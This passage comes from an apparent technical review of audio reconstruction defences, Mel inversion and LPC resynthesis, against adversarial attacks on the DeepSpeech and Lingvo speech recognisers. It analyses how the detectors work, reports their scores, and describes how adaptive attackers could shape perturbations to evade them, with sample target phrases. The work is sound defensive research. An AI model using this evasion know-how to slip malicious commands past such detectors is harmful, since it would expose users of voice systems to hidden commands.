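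The freedom also varies with frequency. About 28 bands are centred in the 64 bins below 1 kHz, a little over two bins per band, while only about 20 are centred in the 256 bins from 4 to 8 kHz, about 13 bins per band. The inverse can therefore estimate the low frequencies, which carry the pitch and the lowest formants, much more closely than the high ones.

Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Neural Vocoder from Range-Null Space Decomposition*, write the split in general form:

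|X| = M⁺M|X| + (I − M⁺M)|X|

Here I is the identity matrix. The Mel bands determine the first term but contain no information about the second, because multiplying it by M gives zero. The pseudoinverse reproduces the first term and sets the second to zero. The result is a smooth spectrogram that matches the Mel bands but lacks the detail within them.

The pseudoinverse can also produce negative magnitudes, which are physically impossible. In the four-bin example, if the first band sums to 6 and the second to 0, it returns (3.6, 4.8, −1.2, −2.4). Since magnitudes can't be negative, a sum of 0 in the second band means that bins two to four are all zero, so the true answer is (12, 0, 0, 0). Non-negative least squares finds this answer because it rules out negative values. Masuyama and colleagues note that Librosa, a popular audio-analysis package, uses this method. However, they point out that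 the solution is usually not unique and that the method treats each frame separately, even though neighbouring frames share some samples.

### Guessing the phase with Griffin-Lim

At this stage, every bin has an estimated magnitude but no phase. The Griffin-Lim algorithm, published in 1984, is the standard way to find the phases. According to Aalto University's *The Griffin-Lim algorithm*, it suits methods such as speech enhancement, which change a signal's magnitudes and leave its phases noisy or missing.

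The algorithm relies on the overlap between frames. With a new frame every 256 samples, almost every sample falls within four frames, and in the STFT of a real recording all four give the same value for it. In an arbitrary array of magnitudes and phases, the values usually conflict. For example, one frame might give 0.3 for a sample and the next −0.1. An array is called consistent if it is the STFT of some waveform.

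Griffin-Lim starts with the estimated magnitudes A and any set of phases, such as zeros. Each pass then does the following:

1. It converts every frame back into samples and combines the overlapping frames by a weighted average, which produces a single waveform.
2. It takes the STFT of that waveform. The new array is consistent, but the averaging has altered its magnitudes.
3. It keeps the new phases and replaces the magnitudes with A. The array has the desired magnitudes again but may no longer be consistent.

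In symbols, one pass is

X ← P_C(P_A(X)), where P_A(X) = A · X/|X| and P_C(X) = STFT(inverse STFT(X))

P_A restores the magnitudes and P_C restores the consistency. After the last pass, the inverse STFT gives the output waveform.

P_A moves to the nearest array with magnitudes A, and P_C moves to the nearest consistent array, so alternating between them can't increase the distance between the two arrays. This distance equals the mismatch between A and the magnitudes of the current waveform, so the mismatch never rises from one pass to the next. Because it also can't fall below zero, it must converge to some value, as *Faster than Fast* (2023) notes in describing the original 1984 proof.

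The search returns an actual waveform, so the result is consistent, but it may not be the original. The original and its sign-flipped copy have the same magnitudes, so the magnitudes alone can't distinguish them. More seriously, the search can get stuck. Fixing a coefficient's magnitude but not its phase restricts it to a circle, and choosing the nearest point on each circle at every pass can lead to a solution that no small step improves but that is far from the best. Where the search ends depends on the starting phases.

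In Mel inversion, the magnitudes A are also wrong from the start. Masuyama and colleagues observe that artificial magnitudes may not match any waveform, in which case the algorithm can only find a compromise. *Generative adversarial network-based approach to signal reconstruction from magnitude spectrograms* (2018) notes that in such cases more iterations may never give high-quality audio. A faster version of the algorithm adds momentum, carrying each update a little further in the direction of the previous one, but it doesn't correct the magnitudes. People used this version for about a decade before Nenov, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) proved that it converges, in *Accelerated Griffin-Lim algorithm*.

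Hussain and colleagues name Local Weighted Sums (LWS) as the alternative. It also relies on consistency. In a consistent array, each coefficient equals a weighted sum of its neighbours in time and frequency, with most of the weight on the closest ones. LWS updates each phase using only those close neighbours, which avoids repeatedly converting the whole signal to a waveform and back.

### Where the distortion comes from

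In *Expediting TTS Synthesis with Adversarial Vocoding*, Neekhara, Donahue and colleagues (2019) tested how much estimated magnitudes and estimated phases each harm the sound. The paper shares three authors with WaveGuard and describes the same sequence of extraction and inversion steps. Listeners rated the naturalness of speech that combined real or estimated magnitudes with real or estimated phases, on a scale from 1 to 5. The team estimated magnitudes from 80 Mel bands with the pseudoinverse, and phases with 60 iterations of Griffin-Lim.

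| Magnitudes | Real phases | Griffin-Lim phases | LWS phases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 4.30 | 3.70 | 4.09 |
| Estimated from 80 Mel bands | 4.04 | 2.48 | 2.51 |

Combining coarse magnitudes from the pseudoinverse with real phases lowered the naturalness score by 0.26 points, and combining LWS phases with real magnitudes lowered it by 0.21. Estimating both lowered it by 1.79, far more than the roughly half a point expected if the two errors simply added up. LWS was clearly better than Griffin-Lim on real magnitudes but only slightly better on estimated ones, so the choice of phase algorithm makes little difference to naturalness once the magnitudes come from the pseudoinverse.

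True phases can make up for coarse magnitudes because they still show where the harmonics lie and when each pulse of the voice occurs. Accurate magnitudes tightly constrain the phases that fit them. When inversion has to estimate both, it fits the phases to inaccurate magnitudes, so errors in the magnitudes lead to errors in the phases.

Masuyama and colleagues reduced this effect by estimating magnitudes and phases together, so that the magnitudes had to agree with both the Mel bands and an actual waveform. They ran 500 iterations and scored 100 test recordings with PESQ, which predicts listeners' quality ratings and has a maximum of around 4.5, and ESTOI, which predicts intelligibility on a scale up to 1. With 80 bands, Griffin-Lim applied to magnitudes estimated beforehand scored 3.31 on PESQ and 0.91 on ESTOI, while the joint method scored 3.68 and 0.95. Part of the distortion therefore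 comes from doing the inversion in two separate stages, and a defender who uses a better inverse will remove some of it. Even the two-stage version scored high on intelligibility, which matters more for speech recognition than how natural the audio sounds.

### Why the number of bands matters little

Mel inversion detects attacks well over a wide range of band counts, whereas most of WaveGuard's transformations detect them best at medium compression. Hussain and colleagues suggest that distortion from phase estimation may explain this.

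Their suggestion makes sense at the high end of the range, where many bands compress the speech only lightly. But Mel inversion has no setting that leaves the audio unchanged, as quantising 16-bit audio to 16 bits or resampling it to its original rate does. Even with one band for every bin, extraction would discard all the phases, and the algorithm would have to estimate new ones. The use of real magnitudes in Neekhara and colleagues' test corresponds to this limiting case, and listeners still rated the Griffin-Lim version 0.6 points below real speech.

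Phase errors can affect a recogniser even if it uses only magnitudes. The phases determine how overlapping frames add up, so badly matched phases make neighbouring frames partly cancel. This alters the magnitudes the recogniser measures in the rebuilt audio.

When few Mel bands remain, removing more lowers the quality of the rebuilt speech only slowly. In another listening test, Neekhara and colleagues varied the number of bands, using the pseudoinverse and LWS throughout. Real speech scored 4.05, while the rebuilt speech scored 3.25 with 80 bands, 2.84 with 40 and 2.68 with 20. The score fell more between real speech and 80 bands than between 80 bands and 20. Twenty bands can still trace the broad spectral envelope, which is roughly what LPC keeps with its 20 coefficients.

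Listening scores are mainly useful for comparisons within a single test. The same combination of 80 bands, pseudoinverse and LWS scored 2.51, 2.91 and 3.25 in the paper's three listening tests of real speech, probably because listeners were comparing it with different alternatives each time. The ratings also measure naturalness, while a detector depends on transcripts. Band count does affect the audio: in Masuyama and colleagues' measurements, doubling the bands from 80 to 160 raised Griffin-Lim's PESQ from 3.31 to 3.82. Hussain and colleagues' explanation is plausible, but confirming it would require a direct test, such as varying the bands while keeping the original phases and checking whether the attack survives.

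### Why the rebuilt speech has audible artefacts

The pseudoinverse spreads each band's energy smoothly over its bins. At high frequencies, where one band can cover several harmonics, this fills the gaps between them and makes voiced sounds noisy or buzzing. A filter bank may also leave out some frequencies. Neekhara and colleagues sampled speech at 22,050 Hz but placed their bands between 125 and 7,600 Hz, so about a third of the bins contributed to no band and the pseudoinverse set them to zero. This removes some of the hiss of sounds such as "s".

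When phase errors make neighbouring frames partly cancel, a steady vowel can waver in loudness and sound metallic or faintly echoing. Phase errors also blur short sounds. The burst of a "t" lasts only a few milliseconds, but the frame that contains it lasts 64, and the burst's timing within the frame is recorded mostly in the phases. If the phases are poorly estimated, the burst's energy spreads out before and after its true position, and the consonant sounds softer.

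Neither the pseudoinverse nor Griffin-Lim uses any knowledge of speech. The pseudoinverse fills in the missing detail with zeros for every sound, and Griffin-Lim can return any waveform whose magnitudes fit. A network trained on recordings can learn which details usually accompany a given Mel spectrogram. The smallest full-band model in *EffVOC* (2026), which takes only Mel coefficients as input, came within 0.05 points of real speech in listeners' ratings.

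## Why reconstruction disturbs the attack more than the words

LPC and Mel inversion change nearly every sample of a recording, whether or not anyone has attacked it. They work as defences only because the speaker's words usually survive the change and the attacker's phrase usually doesn't. This difference has three possible explanations:

- **Information loss.** A description of speech keeps what carries the words and has no room for arbitrary waveform detail, so the perturbation is missing from the rebuilt audio.
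- **Instability.** The attacked transcript depends on a precise pattern and the true transcript does not, so any moderate distortion separates them.
- **Obstruction.** Perturbations that would survive the reconstruction exist, perhaps quiet ones, but the defence makes them hard to find by following gradients.

Hussain and colleagues use the first two explanations. They base their detector on instability, arguing that a transformation adds its own disturbance, which can dominate the perturbation. For LPC and Mel inversion, they also hypothesise that rebuilding audio from a representation modelled on hearing removes the perturbation and keeps the speech. Mehlman and colleagues argue similarly that a Mel spectrogram, which is designed around speech, should retain the words, but that there is no reason to expect it to retain a perturbation that doesn't resemble speech. Obstruction would be the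 worst explanation for a defender, because most of the broken image defences had appeared to work that way.

### How little of the sound people need

The information-loss explanation requires words to survive when most of the waveform's detail is gone. For human listeners, they clearly do.

In *Speech Recognition with Primarily Temporal Cues*, Shannon, Zeng and colleagues (1995) removed nearly all the frequency detail from speech and measured how much people still understood. They split recordings into one to four frequency bands, with an upper limit of 4 kHz. With three bands, the boundaries were at 800 and 1,500 Hz. They extracted each band's envelope, the slow rise and fall in its loudness, and applied it to white noise, which they then filtered to the same band. The result, called noise-vocoded speech, has no harmonics, only a few broad bands of hiss that grow louder and softer.

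Eight people with normal hearing practised for 8 to 10 hours, then identified 16 consonants, eight vowels and the words in simple sentences. With three bands, they got about 90% of the words in the sentences right. Just two bands conveyed more than 90% of the information about a consonant's voicing (whether the vocal folds vibrate) and its manner (whether it is a stop or a nasal, for example). This suggests that speech resynthesised by LPC with noise excitation, which also removes the vibration of the vocal folds, may still convey these features. Information about where in the mouth the speaker makes the consonant depended more on frequency detail and improved with more bands.

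Envelopes limited to changes below 50 Hz worked as well as those that included changes up to 500 Hz, but a 16 Hz limit lowered consonant and sentence scores. An envelope limited to 50 Hz needs about 100 numbers a second, so three bands need roughly 300. WaveGuard's LPC step uses 1,680 numbers a second and updates its filter 80 times a second, so it can follow changes up to about 40 Hz.

Shannon and colleagues concluded that speech recognition can rely mainly on timing. Loizou and Dorman, in *The role of temporal and spectral cues in speech recognition*, interpret the same result differently, suggesting that a few channels already give reasonable frequency resolution. On either interpretation, people can follow speech from the broad distribution of energy over time, which both LPC and the Mel spectrogram keep.

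Sine-wave speech removes different information. It replaces the voice with three or four pure tones that follow the formants. According to *Sinewave Synthesis*, a page of demonstrations, this discards every acoustic attribute of natural speech except the changing pattern of resonances. *Speech perception without traditional speech cues* (1981) reported that listeners could identify a sentence from three such tones, although it didn't sound natural. Expectation mattered a great deal, since only two of the 18 people who were told nothing about the sounds wrote the sentence down correctly. People do far better with a little training. *Hemispheric Asymmetries in Speech Perception* (Rosen, Wise and colleagues, 2011) reports that 16 young adults got an average of about 87% of key words correct.

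For a brain-scanning experiment, Rosen and colleagues reduced sentences to two noisy peaks that followed the lowest two formants, which is close to what LPC with noise excitation would produce if it kept only two resonances. All six people trained on these sounds reported that the sounds were fully intelligible. When the peaks took their frequencies from one sentence and their loudness from another, all 13 participants thought the result sounded like speech, but nobody could understand it. To understand the speech, listeners needed frequency and loudness to change together as they had in the original sentence.

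These experiments show that the words can survive, but not that a recogniser will transcribe them correctly, since a model trained on ordinary recordings is more like an untrained listener. Mehlman and colleagues found that a pre-trained DeepSpeech 2 did worse on speech resynthesised by neural networks even without an attack, and they retrained it on a mixture that was 70% resynthesised.

The experiments also make the strongest version of the information-loss explanation hard to believe. If about 300 numbers a second can encode a sentence, LPC's 1,680 are more than enough to encode the attacker's sentence too. A person would notice if those numbers described a different sentence, but a recogniser may respond to changes too small for a person to notice. For instance, *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) attacks recognisers by altering the features from which a network generates speech. In one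 of its examples, the Mel spectrogram of the attacked speech still had a correlation of 0.97 with that of the clean speech.

### The Mel-feature difficulty

Information loss is harder to use as an explanation when the defence is Mel inversion, because DeepSpeech, like many other recognisers, computes Mel features before its neural network receives any input. A perturbation that fools DeepSpeech has therefore already passed through a Mel projection.

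Let d be the change that the perturbation makes to the 513 magnitudes in one frame. If the recogniser uses the same filter bank M as the defence, the perturbation affects it only through Md. Mel extraction followed by the pseudoinverse keeps M⁺Md and discards (I − M⁺M)d. But the recogniser would have ignored the discarded part anyway:

M(I − M⁺M)d = Md − MM⁺Md = 0

Converting a Mel spectrogram to a linear spectrogram and back leaves it unchanged, because MM⁺M = M for any pseudoinverse M⁺ of the Mel filterbank matrix M. Discarding the phases doesn't affect the recogniser either, because it never uses them.

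If a Mel band has weights of 0.5, 1 and 0.5 and clean magnitudes of (2, 4, 2), its weighted sum is 6. Changing the magnitudes to (2.4, 3.6, 2.4) leaves the sum at 6, so the defence removes a change that had no effect on the recogniser's input. Changing them to (2.4, 4, 2) raises the sum to 6.2. The recogniser responds to this increase, and the defence preserves it.

A perfect inverse would always return a waveform with exactly the Mel spectrogram it was given. Even if that waveform differed from the original in every sample and phase, a recogniser using the same Mel features would still output the attacker's phrase. Discarding what the Mel projection ignores therefore cannot be the only reason Mel inversion works against attacks on DeepSpeech.

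In practice the recogniser and the defence may divide the audio into different frames and frequency bands, so the defence may blur a little of the detail that the recogniser would have used. But a defence that depended on this mismatch would work only because the two programs happened to have different default settings.

Measurements of real perturbations don't support the information-loss explanation either. Mehlman and colleagues compared 100 recordings before and after an untargeted PGD attack and found the perturbations concentrated in the lower Mel bands. Those are the narrowest bands, where the Mel spectrogram keeps the most detail and its inverse is most accurate. Because the study compared Mel spectrograms, it could not detect any part of a perturbation that the Mel bands discard, but that part would not have affected a recogniser with the same bands.

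### Errors in the inversion

Hussain and colleagues anticipate the difficulty and reply that estimating the magnitudes and phases distorts the rebuilt audio enough that its Mel features differ from the original's, but they give no figure for the size of the difference.

Reconstruction disturbs the attack because the Mel features of the rebuilt waveform differ from those the defence extracted. The pseudoinverse preserves the band values, except where negative magnitudes have to be corrected. But Griffin-Lim usually produces a waveform that only approximates the resulting magnitudes, which changes its Mel features. Missing information matters because the inversion has to estimate it, and the errors in that estimate break the attack.

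This makes the reply a form of the instability explanation. It also makes the defence harder to improve, because a better inverse makes clean speech sound more natural but also reproduces the attacked Mel features more accurately. Masuyama and colleagues' joint method, which makes the waveform agree with the Mel bands, should therefore protect a Mel-based recogniser less well than Griffin-Lim does. A neural vocoder, a network trained to generate a waveform from a Mel spectrogram, raises the same concern, and Mehlman and colleagues found that resynthesis with the MelGAN vocoder helps little by itself.

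A direct test would measure how far the perturbation shifts the recogniser's features and how much of that shift remains after inversion, then compare the remainder with the shift that inversion causes in clean speech. If most of the attack's shift remained but inversion added a large shift of its own, instability would be the better explanation.

### LPC and recognisers that read the waveform

The difficulty is less serious for LPC because LPC discards some detail that Mel features keep. The lowest of 80 Mel bands are about 22 Hz apart, while an order-20 LPC filter has at most ten resonances for the whole range up to 8 kHz. If a perturbation slightly raises one low band and lowers the next, a recogniser that uses all 80 bands can respond to the change, but the LPC filter is too smooth to represent it. LPC resynthesis could therefore remove an effective perturbation. The advantage is probably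 smaller against DeepSpeech, because the Mel-frequency cepstrum also smooths over small differences between neighbouring bands.

Information loss is most plausible as an explanation for recognisers that learn their features from raw samples. They may respond to phases, or to how energy is distributed within a Mel band, so the part of the attack that Mel extraction discards could be what fools them. Even a perfect Mel inverse could then stop the attack. Hussain and colleagues' experiments can't test this because both of their targets, DeepSpeech and Lingvo, begin with frequency-band features.

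This protection would shrink if the attacker knew about the defence. They could stop altering phases and fine detail and change only the Mel values, as attackers of Mel-based recognisers already have to. A recogniser that uses phases might also recognise clean speech less accurately after inversion, because inversion replaces the original phases with estimates.

### How fragile the attacked transcript is

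Attacks are fragile partly because of how attackers compute the perturbations. Carlini and Wagner's method lowers the permitted size each time it obtains the target phrase, then searches again. It ends with roughly the quietest perturbation that still works, so the target phrase is likely to be only slightly more probable than its rivals. Clean speech has not been through this search, so a distortion that changes the probabilities a little can undo the attack without changing the transcription of clean speech.

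The attacker's disadvantage grows with the length of the phrase. Suppose a distortion leaves each character of the attacked transcript intact with probability 0.95, and each character of a clean transcript with probability 0.999. If the errors were independent, a 20-character target phrase would survive whole about 36% of the time, and a clean phrase of the same length about 98% of the time. These probabilities are invented, and real errors are not independent, but small differences per character do accumulate over a phrase.

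Simple noise can also disrupt the attack, although it uses no description of speech. *Adversarial Example Devastation and Detection on Speech Recognition System* (2021) added small random noise to an attacked recording from TIMIT, a standard collection of read sentences, and DeepSpeech returned "he had regark suting greacy watch water all yer". The TIMIT sentence is "she had your dark suit in greasy wash water all year". The same kind of noise left the transcript of the normal recording unchanged. The attack had barely changed the sound of the speech, so once the noise disturbed the attack's pattern, the recogniser mostly recovered the original words.

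*Noise Flooding for Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples Against Automatic Speech Recognition* (Rajaratnam, 2018) uses the idea to detect attacks on a model that recognises a small set of spoken commands. The detector adds random noise in five frequency bands. It caught 93.5% of the adversarial examples, and 91.8% of the clips it flagged were adversarial.

In one WaveGuard example, Qin and colleagues' imperceptible attack had changed the transcription of "this is no place for you" to "hey google". Quantisation, resampling, Mel inversion and LPC each restored the original sentence exactly, and filtering recovered all but the first word. These transformations have little in common except that they distort the audio. Across non-adaptive attacks, the simple transformations detected adversarial audio nearly as well as resynthesis did, so the success of resynthesis against these attacks is no reason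 to credit its description of speech.

A defence that works by adding distortion may leave the audio further from the clean original than the attack did. *A Study of the Removability of Speaker-Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) reports this for attacks on speaker recognition. Defences that used no knowledge of the attack reduced its effect on the speaker's apparent identity, but their output had a larger mean squared error relative to clean speech than the attacked audio did. They masked the perturbation with more distortion rather than removing it. The same comparison would be of little use for judging LPC, which produces a large waveform error even on clean speech, so a test of LPC would have to compare features instead.

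Swamping alone does not fully explain the effect. If a transformation worked by adding a disturbance of fixed size, a loud enough perturbation should overcome it. Hussain and colleagues took perturbations computed against undefended DeepSpeech and scaled them to peaks of between 1,000 and 8,000 on the 16-bit scale. Without a defence, DeepSpeech still transcribed the attacked audio exactly as the target phrase. However, the eightfold increase in peak did not help the attack survive resynthesis. The character error rate between the transcript and the target rose from 0.80 to 0.91 after LPC and from 0.81 to 0.92 after Mel inversion.

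Part of the reason is that the distortion from resynthesis grows with the perturbation, because LPC replaces the residual however loud it is and Mel inversion discards every phase. This favours a broader account in which reconstruction destroys certain patterns at any volume. For LPC, that account is compatible with information loss. For Mel inversion against DeepSpeech, the Mel-feature difficulty still applies, and errors in the inversion are the more likely cause. The test is also limited because it scaled up a perturbation from an undefended attack, which was not designed to survive resynthesis at that volume.

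### Inaudible sounds that the description keeps

Neither linear predictive coding nor the Mel spectrogram removes everything people can't hear, though Hussain and colleagues' phrase "perceptually informed" can suggest that they do. The Mel scale follows hearing in using wider bands at high frequencies, but each band records all the energy inside it, audible or not.

A Mel spectrogram can preserve a perturbation that auditory masking hides from a listener. Suppose one Mel band has a value of 100 and its neighbour has a value of 2. A perturbation that adds 2 to the quiet band doubles its value, a rise of 6 dB. The loud sound next to it would probably mask the change for a listener, but the Mel spectrogram records the new value of 4. The recogniser's features are logarithmic, so doubling a quiet band changes them as much as doubling a loud one. A spectrogram with 80 Mel bands also resolves finer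 detail than the ear, which has only about 20 adjacent critical bands below 8 kHz.

Qin and colleagues' imperceptible attack made the Lingvo speech recogniser transcribe a different sentence, yet listeners rarely noticed the perturbations. Lingvo starts from frequency-band features, so the perturbations must have changed those features enough to cause the error. Extracting the features therefore did not remove the attack, though reconstructing audio from them may still disrupt it.

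Keeping a perturbation near loud speech can also help it survive other processing. *MUTE* (2026), which alters recordings to prevent their use in fake talking-head videos, directs its perturbation towards high-energy regions because filtering and denoising are less likely to remove it there. Speech descriptions are also designed to preserve those regions.

LPC and Mel spectrograms also discard some of what people hear. LPC with noise excitation removes the pitch of the voice, and Mel inversion leaves audible artefacts. A representation based on hearing only approximates what usually matters for speech, and an attacker can look for where the approximation is poor.

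### When the search fails

The clearest evidence of obstruction is a failed attack on LPC. Hussain and colleagues used BPDA, replacing LPC's gradient with that of the identity function. Even when they raised the perturbation limit from 2,000 to 16,000, the detector still caught every attack, with an AUC of 1.

For a typical clip, a successful perturbation must have existed within the limit of 16,000. The speech peaks a little under 15,000, so a perturbation within that limit could cancel the speaker and substitute a quiet recording of someone saying the target phrase. That recording would usually transcribe the same way before and after LPC, as ordinary speech does. The attack failed because the identity function pointed the search in the wrong direction, so the failure does not show how loud a perturbation has to be.

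Hussain and colleagues were right to write a differentiable version of LPC, but even exact gradients can be hard to follow. LPC solves a system of equations that can magnify small changes when the speech has a wide dynamic range. Griffin-Lim extracts the phase on every pass by computing X/|X|, which is extremely sensitive to changes in X where |X| is small. A change of 0.01 at right angles to X turns the phase by about half a degree if |X| is 1, but by 45 degrees if |X| is 0.01. Over many passes, these sensitivities can combine into a gradient that is accurate only for very small steps.

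Randomness can also hinder the attacker's search. WaveGuard's LPC step doesn't vary between runs because it uses a fixed seed, which the attacker in its tests also had. Mehlman and colleagues tested a second vocoder that takes random noise as an extra input, and it appeared much more robust than MelGAN. They suggest that the noise may have given the attacker slightly different gradients at each step. If so, an attacker who averages the gradients over the noise should overcome some of that robustness.

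### What an adaptive attacker should find

If information loss protects a system, better gradients and longer searches should help the attacker only up to a point. The perturbation still has to change the LPC coefficients or Mel spectrogram enough to produce the target phrase, which sets a minimum loudness. For LPC, that minimum should rise as the order falls, because fewer coefficients leave fewer ways to imitate the phrase. Mel inversion should raise it little for a recogniser with similar Mel features, since even an attack on the undefended recogniser has to change those features. If an attack on DeepSpeech has to be much louder to survive Mel inversion, most of the increase must come from something other than information loss.

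If reconstruction disrupts the attack because adversarial patterns are unstable, the difficulty of an adaptive attack should depend on how severely a transformation distorts the audio, whatever kind of transformation it is. An adaptive attacker includes the distortion in the search and looks for a pattern that survives it. Carlini and Wagner did this for random noise and MP3 compression, but they needed a louder perturbation. WaveGuard's LPC uses a fixed seed, so the pattern has to survive only one known distortion. If LPC and Mel inversion are about as hard to attack as simpler transformations that do equal damage to clean transcripts, instability is a sufficient explanation.

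If the defence works by obstructing the attacker's search, attacks should become much easier when the search improves. Approximating the reconstruction with the identity function when computing gradients should fail, and using a differentiable reconstruction should do better. A smoother approximation, more iterations or several starting points might do better still. Results would also differ between attacks with the same loudness limit, because the limit would not be what stopped them.

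More than one of these effects can be present, and testing a single attack cannot show how much each contributes. If an attack succeeds at a certain loudness, an attacker doesn't need to be any louder on those recordings, but if it fails, a better attack might still succeed at the same loudness. The most informative comparisons keep the recogniser and the defence fixed and improve only the gradients, or keep the attack fixed and replace the Mel inverse with a more accurate one.

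## Detection of attacks that ignore the defence

WaveGuard's first experiment is the easier, non-adaptive test, in which the attacker does not try to evade the detector. It compares LPC and Mel inversion with three transformations that need little computation, all under the same conditions, so it can show whether rebuilding the speech helps detection in this setting.

### The set-up

Hussain and colleagues used four attacks to make adversarial versions of each of the first 100 clips in the Common Voice test set, which Carlini and Wagner had also attacked. Carlini and Wagner's attack and Neekhara and colleagues' universal perturbation (with a limit of 400 steps) are aimed at DeepSpeech. Qin and colleagues' imperceptible and robust attacks are aimed at Lingvo. For the three targeted attacks, each clip was randomly assigned one of four target phrases: "browse to evil dot com", "hey google",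 "hey google cancel my medical appointment" or "this is an adversarial example".

Without a defence, Carlini and Wagner's attack and the imperceptible attack succeeded on every clip, and the robust attack produced its target phrase on 47% of clips. The universal perturbation counted as successful if it raised the character error rate (CER) above 0.5, which it did on 81% of clips. The team computed that perturbation on the same 100 clips they tested it on, so the 81% does not measure how well it works on new speech.

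The two lower success rates make the detection scores harder to interpret. The paper describes 100 pairs of clean and attacked clips for every attack and doesn't mention excluding failed attacks. The perfect score against the robust attack may therefore include many clips in which the attack had already failed to produce its target phrase.

The detector flags a clip x when

CER(C(x), C(g(x))) > t

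To set the threshold t, Hussain and colleagues attacked 50 other clips and chose the value that most accurately classified the attacked clips and their clean originals. They did this separately for each transformation and recogniser, pooling the two attacks on that recogniser. The thresholds run from 0.32 for filtering to 0.48 for resampling on DeepSpeech, and from 0.26 for quantisation to 0.48 for resampling on Lingvo, so a clip is flagged only if more than a quarter of the characters in its transcript change.

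### What the simple transformations remove

Quantisation rounds each sample to one of a small number of levels. WaveGuard uses 64 levels (6 bits). If they cover the whole 16-bit range, they are 1,024 steps apart, while Carlini and Wagner's attack needs an average peak of only 81 steps against undefended DeepSpeech. Suppose a clean sample is 3,000 and the attack adds 60. Both 3,000 and 3,060 round to 3,072, so the perturbation disappears from that sample. But 3,560 rounds to 3,072 and 3,620 rounds to 4,096, so a difference of 60 steps becomes 1,024. A change of 81 steps crosses a rounding boundary in about one sample in 13, so quantisation removes the perturbation from most samples and enlarges it in a few. Rounding also changes the speech itself by up to 512 steps per sample.

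Resampling lowers the sampling rate and then fills in the missing samples by interpolation. The paper's results table gives the lower rate as "6000 kHz", evidently an error for 6,000 Hz, since the original audio has only 16,000 samples per second. A rate of 6,000 Hz can represent frequencies only up to 3,000 Hz, so resampling removes the part of the perturbation between 3,000 and 8,000 Hz, along with much of the hiss of an "s". It changes the part below 3,000 Hz very little, so it may leave much of an attack in place if the attack is concentrated at low frequencies, as Mehlman and colleagues' PGD attack was.

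The third method uses shelf filters to reduce, but not remove, the low and high ends of the spectrum. The software sets the cut-offs for each recording from its spectral centroid, which is the average frequency weighted by magnitude. It computes the centroid for each frame, takes the median over all frames, and reduces frequencies above 1.5 times that median or below a tenth of it. For a clip with a median centroid of 1,500 Hz, the cut-offs would be 2,250 Hz and 150 Hz. The gain is −30, presumably in decibels, which would divide amplitudes well outside the cut-offs by about 32. The perturbation is almost unchanged between the cut-offs, where most of the information about vowels also lies.

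Each of these methods leaves a large part of the signal open to the attacker. Filtering and resampling, at least, remove a perturbation only where they also remove speech.

### Scoring a transcript pair

In one example, the imperceptible attack changed a clip's transcript from "this is no place for you" to "hey google", and LPC changed it back. The detector has no access to the clean clip, so it compares "hey google" with the transcript after LPC.

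"Hey google" has 10 characters, counting the space, and the longer transcript has 24. Turning the shorter into the longer with the fewest edits keeps five characters in order (h, the space, o, l and e), replaces the other five and inserts 14. That makes 19 edits, so the CER is 19/24 = 0.79. The threshold for LPC on Lingvo is 0.46, so the detector flags the clip. Resampling, quantisation and Mel inversion produce the same pair of transcripts here, and the CER exceeds their thresholds too.

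Quantisation misses another of the examples. The robust attack made Lingvo output "hey google cancel my medical appointment", and after quantisation the transcript was "hey de laggle cancel my medical appointment". Turning "google" into "de laggle" takes six edits, and dividing by the 43 characters of the longer transcript gives 0.14. This is below the threshold of 0.26 for quantisation on Lingvo, so the clip passes as clean with most of the malicious command intact.

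### The scores

Hussain and colleagues report AUC and also accuracy at the thresholds chosen in advance. Each cell below gives both, in that order.

| Transformation | Carlini and Wagner | Imperceptible | Robust | Universal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling, 6,000 Hz | 1.00, 100% | 1.00, 100% | 1.00, 100% | 0.91, 88% |
| Quantisation, 6 bits | 0.99, 98.5% | 1.00, 99% | 0.93, 95% | 0.92, 88% |
| Shelf filtering | 1.00, 99.5% | 1.00, 100% | 1.00, 100% | 0.92, 86% |
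| Mel inversion, 80 bands | 1.00, 100% | 1.00, 100% | 1.00, 100% | 0.97, 92% |
| LPC, order 20 | 1.00, 100% | 1.00, 100% | 1.00, 100% | 0.91, 83% |

The methods detect the targeted attacks almost equally well. Resampling, which takes a few lines of code and uses no model of speech, matches both kinds of resynthesis on all three attacks. Only quantisation does worse, mainly on the robust attack, and the missed clip above shows how that can happen.

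The methods differ more on the universal perturbation, and the resynthesis methods don't do better as a group. Mel inversion has the highest accuracy and AUC. LPC has the lowest accuracy of the five, but its AUC equals that of resampling, so the two methods separate adversarial clips from clean ones about equally well across all thresholds. LPC's accuracy may be lower partly because its threshold also had to work for a targeted attack.

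These are small samples. If each accuracy covers 100 attacked and 100 clean clips, as the half-percent steps suggest, Mel inversion made 16 mistakes on the universal attack, resampling and quantisation made 24 each, and LPC made 34. The gap between Mel inversion and LPC is probably real, but the eight-clip gap between Mel inversion and resampling or quantisation could easily be due to chance.

Hussain and colleagues say universal perturbations are harder to detect because they distort the original transcript without steering it towards a very different phrase. The distorted transcript still shares letters with the true one, so the CER between them stays lower. Failed attacks may also be part of the reason. By the paper's criterion, the perturbation failed on 19 of the 100 clips, and where it changed the transcript only slightly, a transformation had little to undo. A detector that missed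 only those 19 and made no other mistakes would score 90.5%. Missing a failed attack does the user little harm, so the accuracies in the last column may understate how well all five methods protect users.

The robust attack was the most likely to escape detection, since Qin and colleagues had computed it to survive simulated room acoustics. Under most transformations, its transcripts changed less than those of the imperceptible attack, but still far more than those of clean audio. Robustness to reverberation evidently doesn't make a perturbation robust to the loss of all frequencies above 3,000 Hz.

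The scores compare well with those of an earlier detector that needs no transformation, described in *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2018). It transcribes the first half of a clip on its own and compares the result with the start of the full transcript. The two nearly agree for clean speech, but in one attacked clip the full transcript was "hey google" and the first half gave "he is". Using word error rate to compare the transcripts, the detector reached an AUC of 0.94 on Common Voice and 0.93 on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings, against Carlini and Wagner's attack. Hussain and colleagues note that later attackers who took the comparison into account fooled this detector every time.

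### Why compression can be too weak or too strong

The settings in the table come from a sweep in which Hussain and colleagues measured the AUC against Carlini and Wagner's attack at 4 to 16 bits, sampling rates of 2,000 to 16,000 Hz, LPC orders of 4 to 40, and 5 to 256 Mel bands. They did not tune the filter.

The weakest setting in the sweep quantises 16-bit audio to 16 bits, which leaves it unchanged. The two transcripts are therefore identical for every clip, attacked or clean, so every score is 0 and the AUC is 0.5. With slightly stronger compression, most attacks still work and their scores stay near 0, as do those of clean speech.

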